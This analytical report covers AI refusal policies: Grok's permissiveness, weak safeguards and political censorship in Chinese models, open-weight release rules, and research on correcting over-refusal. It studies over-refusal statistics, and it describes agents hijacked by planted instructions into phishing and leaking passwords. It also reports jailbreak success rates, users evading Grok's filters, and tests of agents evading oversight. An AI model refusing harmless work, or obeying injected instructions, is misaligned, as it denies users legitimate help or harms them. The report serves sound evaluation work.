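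The second episode involved Grok 4 Fast, released later that year, and this time xAI aimed to remove refusals. xAI's models typically completed more than 90% of the requests in SpeechMap's test, but Grok 4 Fast completed about 78%. After SpeechMap published the result, someone from xAI asked for a retest, and the company changed the system prompt. On the retest, the reasoning version's completion rate rose from 77.5% to 94.1%, and the non-reasoning version's rose from 77.9% to 97.9%.

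The test has roughly 2,100 prompts, so the second of those rises means that refused or evaded requests fell from about 460 to about 45. After seeing the score, xAI removed Grok 4 Fast's added caution by editing some text, without announcing a new model or policy.

SpeechMap's founder called this the project's first major success. The episode is good evidence that xAI cared about its reputation for permissiveness, since no law or customer contract required it to satisfy a small, donation-funded volunteer project. It is weaker evidence of what users wanted, because SpeechMap is a benchmark and nobody reported widespread complaints. It also doesn't show that xAI corrected over-refusal, because SpeechMap doesn't measure whether the new prompt made Grok more helpful with harmful requests too.

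### Downloads, traffic and the demand for sexual content

The most striking sign of commercial success came during the image scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower showing that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than in the same period of December. Grok rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT among free apps in Apple's store into the top ten. Musk boasted that it was reaching first place "in one country after another".

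Permissiveness was only one of several possible causes of the rise. Publicity clearly mattered too. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account on X over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. xAI had added the editing tools to X during December, but use grew about fourteenfold only after Musk showed people what they did. Still, a tool that refused to alter photographs of real people would not have spread in this way.

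Distribution through X also mattered, because anyone with an account could use the image tools without installing anything, and everyone could see the results in public replies. When X limited image generation to some paying users on 8 January, the number of images fell considerably. The restriction did not cover Grok's separate app or website, so some of the January downloads may have come from people who had lost free access on X. Musk was also promoting a new Grok model that month, so some users may have come for better answers.

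In June 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, as Bell (2026) put it in *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*. The estimate came from two former xAI employees, according to 24matins' *Grok* (2026), a French summary of the report. Some people used Grok's coding models to get around its filters and make sexual content, which suggests that demand went beyond what xAI allowed.

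Sexual requests could make up most of the traffic even if most users never made one. If one person in ten made ten sexual requests a day and the other nine made one ordinary request each, sexual requests would be 10 out of 19, or 53% of the traffic. The share would also look high if few people used Grok for anything else. It is still the best available evidence of demand for permissiveness itself, because rivals declined much of this material, and a better model or more publicity would not explain why people asked for it. But this evidence covers only sexual content. None of these figures shows that many people chose Grok for its political answers, and Mistral's models answered political questions just as readily.

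### Users, revenue and business customers

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and filed to go public in May. The filing provided the first detailed figures on Grok's business. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* compared Grok's user numbers with OpenAI's. Osmonbekov's *Top analyst* (2026) added figures on paying users and the tracking firm Ramp's data on business adoption.

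| Measure | Grok or xAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 117 million a month (March 2026) | ChatGPT: more than 900 million a week |
| Share of users who pay | 1.6% | ChatGPT: roughly 5% (2025) |
| Share of businesses that have adopted it | 3% | OpenAI and Anthropic: 40% each |

The first row understates the gap, because a monthly count includes people who open the app once and a weekly count misses some of them. Grok also had help from the existing audience of Musk's companies, an advantage most challengers lack. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users, and Grok's 117 million is about a fifth of that.

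It is harder to say how much money permissiveness earned. The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter, notes that SpaceX's filing gives no separate revenue for Grok subscriptions or for developers' use of xAI's models. According to the filing, X and Grok subscriptions together brought in $365 million more in 2025 than in 2024, but X had 4.4 million paying subscribers and Grok only 1.9 million. If every Grok subscriber paid the lowest US price of $10 a month, the total would be $19 million a month. The true total is probably higher because some plans cost more.

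Even ten times that amount would be far below the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for access to its data centres. SpaceX's AI business therefore stood to earn much more from renting computers to one of the least permissive providers than it plausibly could from Grok's subscribers.

The costs are also hard to attribute to Grok's looser restrictions. In a filing that required it to list its risks, SpaceX told investors that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried heightened risks, including reputational harm and non-consensual imagery. It had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, which covered complaints about Grok's sexualised images as well as other disputes. Advertising sales also dropped by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, when the image scandal occurred. SpaceX blamed an overhaul of its tools for advertisers, and the figures don't show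 whether some advertisers left because of the images.

Later results are larger but even less informative about Grok. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI division took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.56 billion in the second. That total combines Grok and X with computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, and with the newly acquired coding company Cursor. In the first quarter, before the leases grew, the division brought in $818 million, about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter, according to *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (Axios, 2026).

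The analysts whom Osmonbekov interviewed attributed Grok's 3% share of businesses to stronger competitors, which Keith Snyder of the Center for Financial Research and Analysis said could "do everything better right now". Companies also had reason to avoid a permissive model, since a firm that builds on Grok takes on some of the embarrassment if the chatbot insults a customer. But if the analysts were right, Grok would have struggled with businesses however often it refused, and competitors would have little reason to loosen their own rules to win corporate customers. They had more reason to copy Grok in the consumer market, where sexual content attracted heavy use, though few of Grok's users paid.

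Musk also seems to have concluded that xAI was losing in coding. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, and Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind". *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays this from a report in The Information that relied on five anonymous insiders. Musk wanted Cursor to help xAI catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic in coding. The same month, *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It* (Yildirim, 2026) noted that xAI still offered sexual content through "Spicy" mode, with tighter restrictions than before.

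## Chinese developers: weaker safeguards against misuse, stricter political limits

Critics often say that Chinese developers compete the way xAI did, by offering fewer restrictions. In February 2026, Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) described Chinese models as cheaper and faster, with "less regard" for copyright and likeness rights. Offering fewer restrictions could mean that the developers advertise permissiveness, that their safeguards are weak, or that they publish weights from which anyone can remove the safeguards. There is good evidence that safeguards are weak and removable, but the evidence for advertised permissiveness comes mainly from one video generator.

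### What Chinese developers advertise

Z.ai called its open-weight model GLM-5.2 "the strongest open-source model" on standard coding benchmarks when it released the model in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) quoted the claim and largely accepted it in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which does not discuss refusals.

Price is another attraction. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes the worldwide spread of Chinese models to low prices, open weights and liberal licences. Its report found that some sold for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American models on OpenRouter, a platform where developers can compare and switch models, according to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release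 in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Developers looking for a cheap model would choose it even if it refused as often as its rivals.

The plainest advertising for an unrestricted Chinese model came from the American startup Abliteration, not from Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 it had modified.

Chinese developers also publish little about their safeguards. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of launch. The companies may have run tests privately. But a company that wanted to attract customers with weak safeguards would have to tell them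 about those safeguards, so it looks more like the companies give this low priority than like they are using weak safeguards to win customers.

### Weak safeguards in government tests

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards). The American models responded to 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

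The 94% figure measures how easily a known trick defeats the safeguards, so it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek intended. A developer can want its model to refuse to help criminals and fail to make it do so reliably. The same evaluation found that agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over the user's passwords. No customer wants this defect, so it is even harder to read as a sales strategy than the 94% figure.

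GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed in July 2026, did better. It refused most of 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

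But GLM-5.2's safeguards had large gaps. It never refused on ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for software flaws and stated no criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

People who defend computer systems also need exploits, so a model's willingness to write them is not always a failure. OpenAI addresses this by offering its Daybreak security tiers only to approved defenders. Z.ai could screen users of its own service in a similar way, but it cannot check who downloads its model weights.

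The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. CAISI tested it jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute and published the results a week later, before the planned release of the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations in any of the tests. The evaluation covered only cyber tasks, so it doesn't show how Kimi K3 handles biology or other dangerous subjects.

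CAISI's setup also widened the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' filters in place, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any. The results fairly represent what someone gets by downloading the weights, but they are a poor guide to Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test and which may block more.

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has an interest in the result, too. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek findings, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The department also controls when results are published. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings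 went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive.

None of this makes the numbers wrong. CAISI also published results that favoured GLM-5.2, and the British institute put its name to the Kimi K3 findings. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that took no money from DeepSeek, found in October 2026 that V4.1 Flash behaved more safely than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several tests but still had serious gaps. According to AsiaOne, Fangcun's 34 evaluations mostly tested whether an agent oversteps its instructions or evades oversight, so they neither confirm nor contradict CAISI's figures on misuse. Chinese safeguards are weaker than American ones but are getting better. CAISI saw improvement between DeepSeek's 2025 models and GLM-5.2, and Fangcun's results are consistent with that trend.

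### Stricter political limits

Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 came last in the Future of Free Speech's ranking. Their political restrictions suggest that the developers were not competing by removing limits. The Future of Free Speech notes that China's rules require models to align with "socialist core values". A developer that wants to serve the public in China must comply, whatever its users would prefer.

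A Chinese developer can comply with China's political content rules by filtering its own service or by training the model, but only the effects of training remain in downloaded weights. A political limit that appears in a self-hosted copy abroad therefore comes from the model itself, and in this way a Chinese rule can affect a user in Brazil.

Political limits can also lead a model to answer with the official line, which a count of refusals would miss. CAISI looked for this and found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

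The limits can vary by language. In late 2025 CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the same kind of political questions in four languages and measured how many of the Party's talking points its answers matched. They matched about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. This could be because Moonshot deliberately applied the rules where Chinese regulators would look, or because the model was trained on Chinese text that censors had already shaped, and the scores alone don't show which.

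The political limits on Chinese models are narrow and concern what the Chinese Communist Party cares about, so these models are not stricter on every political request. DeepSeek-V3.1 matched GPT-5 on the think tank's prompts, and both DeepSeek models in the Oversight Board's test refused less often than Claude.

R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, still complied with 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken. It was also the most heavily censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. The two results aren't directly comparable, because CAISI tested censorship with ordinary questions, and a jailbreak might have broken the political limits too. Still, the results suggest that DeepSeek put its effort where the law demanded it. Chinese law gave the company a strong reason to avoid offending the Party and apparently a weaker one to stop foreign users from attacking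 computer networks.

### Hailuo and Seedance

Among Chinese developers, MiniMax came closest to selling permissiveness outright. The Shanghai company markets its video generator, Hailuo, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". One promotional video showed Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park and invited viewers to "just type what you want", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that summarised the studios' complaint. MiniMax owned neither character, and it also paid Instagram users to promote Hailuo with the studios' characters.

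Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery wrote to MiniMax in August 2025, naming more than 30 characters that its Hailuo model reproduced. They say they received no substantive reply, and they sued in California on 16 September. The studios allege that Hailuo already blocked violence and nudity. If so, MiniMax knew how to restrict its model and chose not to protect the studios' characters, which were helping it sell subscriptions of up to $199.99 a month.

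In 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case, partly because of the adverts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a law firm's summary. The judge accepted that such targeted advertising could count as inducing users to infringe. A ruling at this stage decides only that the claims are plausible, but it gives companies a reason to be careful about boasting in their adverts. MiniMax's application for a US trademark helped to bring it under the court's jurisdiction.

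ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. It promoted the model's capability, calling it a "substantial leap", according to *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement* (Mann, 2026). Publicity about what the model allowed came from users. A realistic video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt went viral, and the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big studios, complained that Seedance lacked "meaningful safeguards". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' voices and faces, SpaceDaily reported.

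Over the following days five studios sent cease-and-desist letters. Warner Bros., quoted by ArcaMax, accused ByteDance of "a deliberate design choice". ByteDance promised safeguards. On 20 February the MPA sent its own letter, its first to a major AI company, saying it needed "far more than general statements" and asking for specific steps within a week.

The dispute ended with an agreement that ByteDance and the MPA announced on 17 August. It sets out a shared framework for protecting intellectual property in ByteDance's image and video models, and covers TikTok and the editing app CapCut, among other services. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) says that ByteDance had already improved the protections in Seedance 2.5, the next version. The parties shared few details, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails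 to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, so it is hard to judge how much Seedance now blocks.

The announcement concerned intellectual property and did not mention actors' likenesses, although a video of two actors had started the dispute. Nobody announced a framework for people whose faces appear in strangers' videos. Unlike studios, these people usually don't own valuable characters or employ lawyers.

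American developers have also given rights holders weak protection. The same studios had sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025, and rights holders objected to OpenAI's Sora 2 that autumn. ByteDance's retreat shows that a Chinese company will add limits to protect third parties when they can threaten its foreign business.

### Whether open weights cap every other provider's limits

If OpenAI refuses to help a criminal write an exploit, and the criminal then gets the same help from a downloaded Chinese model with its refusals removed, OpenAI's refusal has kept the company out of the crime but has not protected the victim. On this argument, a closed provider can withhold only the help that the best open-weight model cannot give, however strict the provider's rules.

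The first counterargument is that this difference amounts to a few months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and equal in cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those lags of about six and four months fall within the four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated for open models. At the start of 2025 the gap was six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

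For the most dangerous work, the difference was larger than those averages imply:

| Cyber test, July 2026 | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on exploit development | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code on the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in a simulated 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The institutes switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would not have got these results from them. In this case, a closed provider's safeguards withhold an ability that open-weight models did not yet have. But Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot has since released its weights, as TechInformed reports. The simulation had no active defenders, which made it easier to attack than a real network. The British institute warns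 of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models.

Closed providers' refusals may also limit what their open-weight rivals can do months later. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, a practice known as distillation. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than at general tasks, because Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests and there would have been few such answers to copy. This explanation depends on an accusation that Kratsios has an interest in making.

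Running a large model also takes equipment. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says anyone can customise open weights if they have "sufficient hardware". MiniMax's new M4 model has 2.7 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, the compressed format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, they would fill 2.7 terabytes, or the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips at 141 gigabytes apiece. That is too much for a home computer, but a company can rent the chips and sell access to thousands of customers, which is Abliteration's business. Hosting costs therefore give governments and cloud companies someone to regulate, but they do little to stop an individual once such a service exists.

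Open weights matter least for casual misuse. Grok's sexualised images spread through a tool built into X, and most people who used it would probably not have set up their own model. Minimum safeguards in a popular product can prevent a great deal of such harm, even if a determined person can get round them elsewhere.

By December 2026, some developers that publish weights had begun to restrict what they released. DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the company tests models intended for open release without the filters it uses on its own service. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that MiniMax kept some of M4's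 capabilities out of the public version and planned to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. American studios were suing MiniMax at the time for having too few limits.

DeepSeek's policy sorts each planned release by comparing it with models that already exist, as 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out:

| Level of risk | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|
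| Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may release them |
| At or above that model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| At or above the frontier | No release unless the analysis documents a margin of safety |

The lowest level assumes that a model adds little danger if something at least as risky can already be downloaded. This is the earlier argument about capped floors, which an open-weight developer is now using to set its own limits. It makes sense for any single release, but the threshold rises whenever another company publishes a riskier model. DeepSeek could therefore release a model next year without its committee's approval, even if the same model would need that approval today.

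## Correcting refusals of harmless requests

Established providers had a reason to loosen their models even without permissive rivals, because those models were refusing many harmless requests. A provider corrects over-refusal when it fixes these mistakes without giving more help to people with harmful aims. From the outside, such a correction is hard to distinguish from a general drop in caution, since users see fewer refusals either way.

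### Why safety training causes false refusals

Providers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests. The model learns to associate refusal with whatever those requests have in common, including words such as "kill" or "virus" that also appear in innocent questions. It may therefore refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process, which means stopping a running program.

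Reliance on wording also leads models to answer harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise but refused when it began "Tell me how to", although both prompts asked for the same information.

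Even a model that interpreted every sentence correctly would make some mistakes, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning a poisoning can type the same question.

Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses everything above a cut-off. Harmful requests mostly score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. If the provider raises the cut-off, the model answers more of both. To avoid that trade-off, the provider has to make the scores more accurate. It can train the model on harmless requests that look dangerous, or find out more about who is asking, as some providers do with gated access for cyber and biology work.

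*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method in which the model's reward on harmless prompts is the average of two scores, one for helpfulness and one for not refusing. Rewarding the model for not refusing on every prompt would make it more compliant in general, so the method depends on first sorting the training prompts correctly.

### How to tell a correction from a lower floor

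Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 2,000 are harmful, and refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The provider then cuts the refusal rate for harmless requests to 0.5%, while the rate for harmful requests either stays at 90% or falls to 70%.

| | Before | Correction | Lowered floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 1,800 (90%) | 1,800 (90%) | 1,400 (70%) |
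| Harmless requests refused | 19,960 (2%) | 4,990 (0.5%) | 4,990 (0.5%) |
| All refusals | 21,760 | 6,790 | 6,390 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 8% | 27% | 22% |
| Harmful requests answered | 200 | 200 | 600 |

Only 8% of the original refusals are correct. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more refusals than the harmful requests do.

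The overall refusal rate falls from about 2.2% to 0.7% with the correction and to 0.6% with the lowered floor, and no user would notice the difference between those two results. The share of refusals that are right also rises in both cases. The only clear difference is in the last row, where the number of harmful requests answered triples when the floor is lowered. A falling refusal rate, such as the one Meta reported for Llama 4, is therefore not enough to show that a provider made the correction rather than lowered the floor.

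Youden's J combines the two error rates into one score, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the model refuses both kinds equally often. In the example, J is 0.88 at first, 0.895 with the correction and 0.695 with the lowered floor.

These counts treat all harmful answers alike, though help with shoplifting is much less serious than help with a nerve agent, so a fair test also needs to measure severity. A provider might also decide that 14,970 fewer false refusals are worth 400 more harmful answers. Someone could defend that policy choice, but it isn't a correction, and most of the people it might harm are not the users who benefit.

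### Early complaints and the first tests

Over-refusal became a well-known complaint in 2023, when users mocked Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for refusing plainly harmless requests. Both companies have since replaced those models.

Researchers then built tests for the problem, two of which *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) summarises. XSTest has 250 hand-written safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts and 32 models, and the models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests. In terms of the danger score, the models differed largely in where they set the cut-off.

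In March 2024 Anthropic advertised Claude 3 as less likely than earlier versions to refuse harmless prompts close to its limits. Meta promised fewer false refusals with Llama 3 the following month. Both companies were competing with OpenAI and each other, and fewer needless refusals made their models more attractive. Neither political pressure nor Grok's success convincingly explains these changes, because Donald Trump had not yet returned to office and Grok was less than six months old.

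### What a refusal costs the provider

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better response. Pasch (*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons, using a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples to find the refusals. According to Kireyev (*RAW*, 2026), a refusal on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. The usual rate is below 50%, probably because voters can also declare a tie.

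A drop that large suggests that refusing puts a model at a disadvantage, but prompts that draw refusals differ from other prompts, and Pasch did not adjust for this. A user who votes against a refusal also won't necessarily stop being a customer.

Kireyev came closer to measuring the causal effect of refusals by using the randomness in models' responses. A model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. If chance decides which user gets the refusal, the difference in what those users do next is the effect of refusing. Kireyev applied this method to public logs of conversations with 15 models and checked whether users sent another message.

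The data allowed 13 precise estimates, some for the same model in different sets of logs. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, with the largest effect for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, and the estimate for the newer GPT-4.1 mini was within one percentage point of zero. In one set of logs, users who were refused seemed more likely to continue, apparently because persistent people kept retrying the same request.

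So refusals lead some users to leave the conversation, but how many depends on the model and its audience. The method doesn't measure whether they leave the service for good, and most of the models are now old.

Neither study separates false refusals from justified ones. Kireyev looked at prompts that a moderation filter rated at least slightly risky, because that is where refusals occur. A nurse with a question about overdoses may leave after a refusal, and so may someone who wanted a phishing email. A provider that watches only votes and message counts would learn that it should refuse less, but not which refusals to drop.

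Satisfaction scores can be misleading too, because a provider can raise them somewhat by making its refusals more helpful, without giving people what they asked for. In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people rated refusals below hallucinations, answers in which a model makes things up. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Two earlier user studies, cited in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that people dislike a curt refusal more than one that includes an explanation or offers something useful.

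### Safe completions in GPT-5

OpenAI used a method called safe completions to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Its earlier models learned to judge the prompt and then either comply or refuse. Safe completions instead trains the model on whether its answer would be safe, which allows it to give a partial answer.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, it writes its own responses and receives a reward for each. One grader scores safety (*s*) from 0 to 1, another scores helpfulness (*h*) from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

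*r* = *h* × *s*

With some invented scores for a question that could have a dangerous use, the rewards might be:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

For a harmless question, a complete answer would earn 1 and a flat refusal 0.1, so training strongly discourages false refusals. But the formula doesn't require perfect safety. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 would earn 0.63, slightly more than the general guidance would. Whether such a response comes out ahead depends largely on how severely the safety grader penalizes small violations.

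Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's responses were more helpful, and they were safe more often, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. The new method made the model stricter on the firework question, which o3 had answered in full. GPT-5 withheld the numbers and pointed to professional standards and the manufacturer's data.

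GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher on benign prompts and more than a point higher, on a four-point scale, on malicious ones.

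The large gain on malicious prompts has little to do with over-refusal. A flat refusal scored lowest on the scale, and safety advice or a harmless alternative scored higher, so a model could gain a point while still withholding what the user wanted. The small gain on benign prompts better measures how much OpenAI corrected over-refusal.

OpenAI also changed the rule it was training the model to follow. Under the old policy on wrongdoing, the model refused requests that too closely resembled a request for "advice or instructions". The new test is whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For example, a user can now get a broad overview of how car thieves work. The old refusal followed the old policy, so allowing the overview is partly a policy change and partly a correction.

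The automated graders judged safety by OpenAI's policy, which may have favoured a model trained on that policy. The human reviewers never saw the policy, so their ratings are a useful check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they judged 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. OpenAI designed and ran this study of its own product, but the results are the best evidence that a major provider made a model more helpful without making it less safe.

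Other developers' models now also give partial help. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from six families and found that 39% of refusals included some substantive, safer help. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

### Fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude models

The results of an outside comparison are less favourable. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 prompts to two generations of models from four developers. Professional testers wrote the prompts to draw out harmful responses, and half of the prompts used images. Human raters scored each response from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful" and marked flat refusals separately.

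| Older and newer model | Flat refusals | At least mildly harmful | Very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19.2% → 26.6% | 9.4% → 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 10.7% → 19.1% | 3.2% → 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 54.9% | 37.6% → 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 31.1% → 40.0% | 38.6% → 33.9% | 20.5% → 18.2% |

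Flat refusals almost disappeared from GPT-5. Harmless responses that engaged with the prompt mostly replaced them, rising from 18% to 73% of all ratings. Mildly harmful responses became more common, but the most harmful ones fell by nearly half. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that GPT-5's unsafe responses tended to be less severe. Whether the change counts as a correction depends on how many mildly harmful answers one would accept to avoid a seriously harmful one.

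Claude refused less and became more harmful by both measures. The share of ratings that were at least mildly harmful nearly doubled. The rise in the most serious category was small, about nine of the 726 responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest share in that category of any newer model. Different groups of raters scored the two generations, which could explain some of the increase in mild ratings. Even so, the results don't support the idea that Anthropic cut refusals without reducing safety.

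Every prompt in this study was an attack, so Ford and colleagues could not measure refusals of harmless requests. Their results address only half of the test, which is whether the models gave more harmful help. Mistral's newer model refused less often than its predecessor and was also less harmful, so refusal rates and harmfulness can change independently.

### Claude's refusals in biology

In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on both harmless and harmful requests, running every prompt five times. Their benchmark has 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins, in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the task stays much the same but the protein changes. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and the dual-use version uses one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. Another 15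 prompts openly ask for something harmful.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |

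Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 made many more false refusals, with no measured gain. It refused 23 prompts that both earlier models had answered, 21 of them benign and two borderline, and answered none that they had refused. Youden's J, calculated from the benign and dual-use prompts, fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

The benchmark could not have shown an increase in refusals of the dual-use or openly harmful prompts, since the earlier versions already refused all of them. Anthropic may have tightened its limits against disguised requests or jailbreaks, but Weidener and colleagues did not test those. They suspect that a filter produced many of the refusals, because nearly all of Claude's came with the same kind of explanation. If so, Anthropic could have changed the refusal rate without retraining the model.

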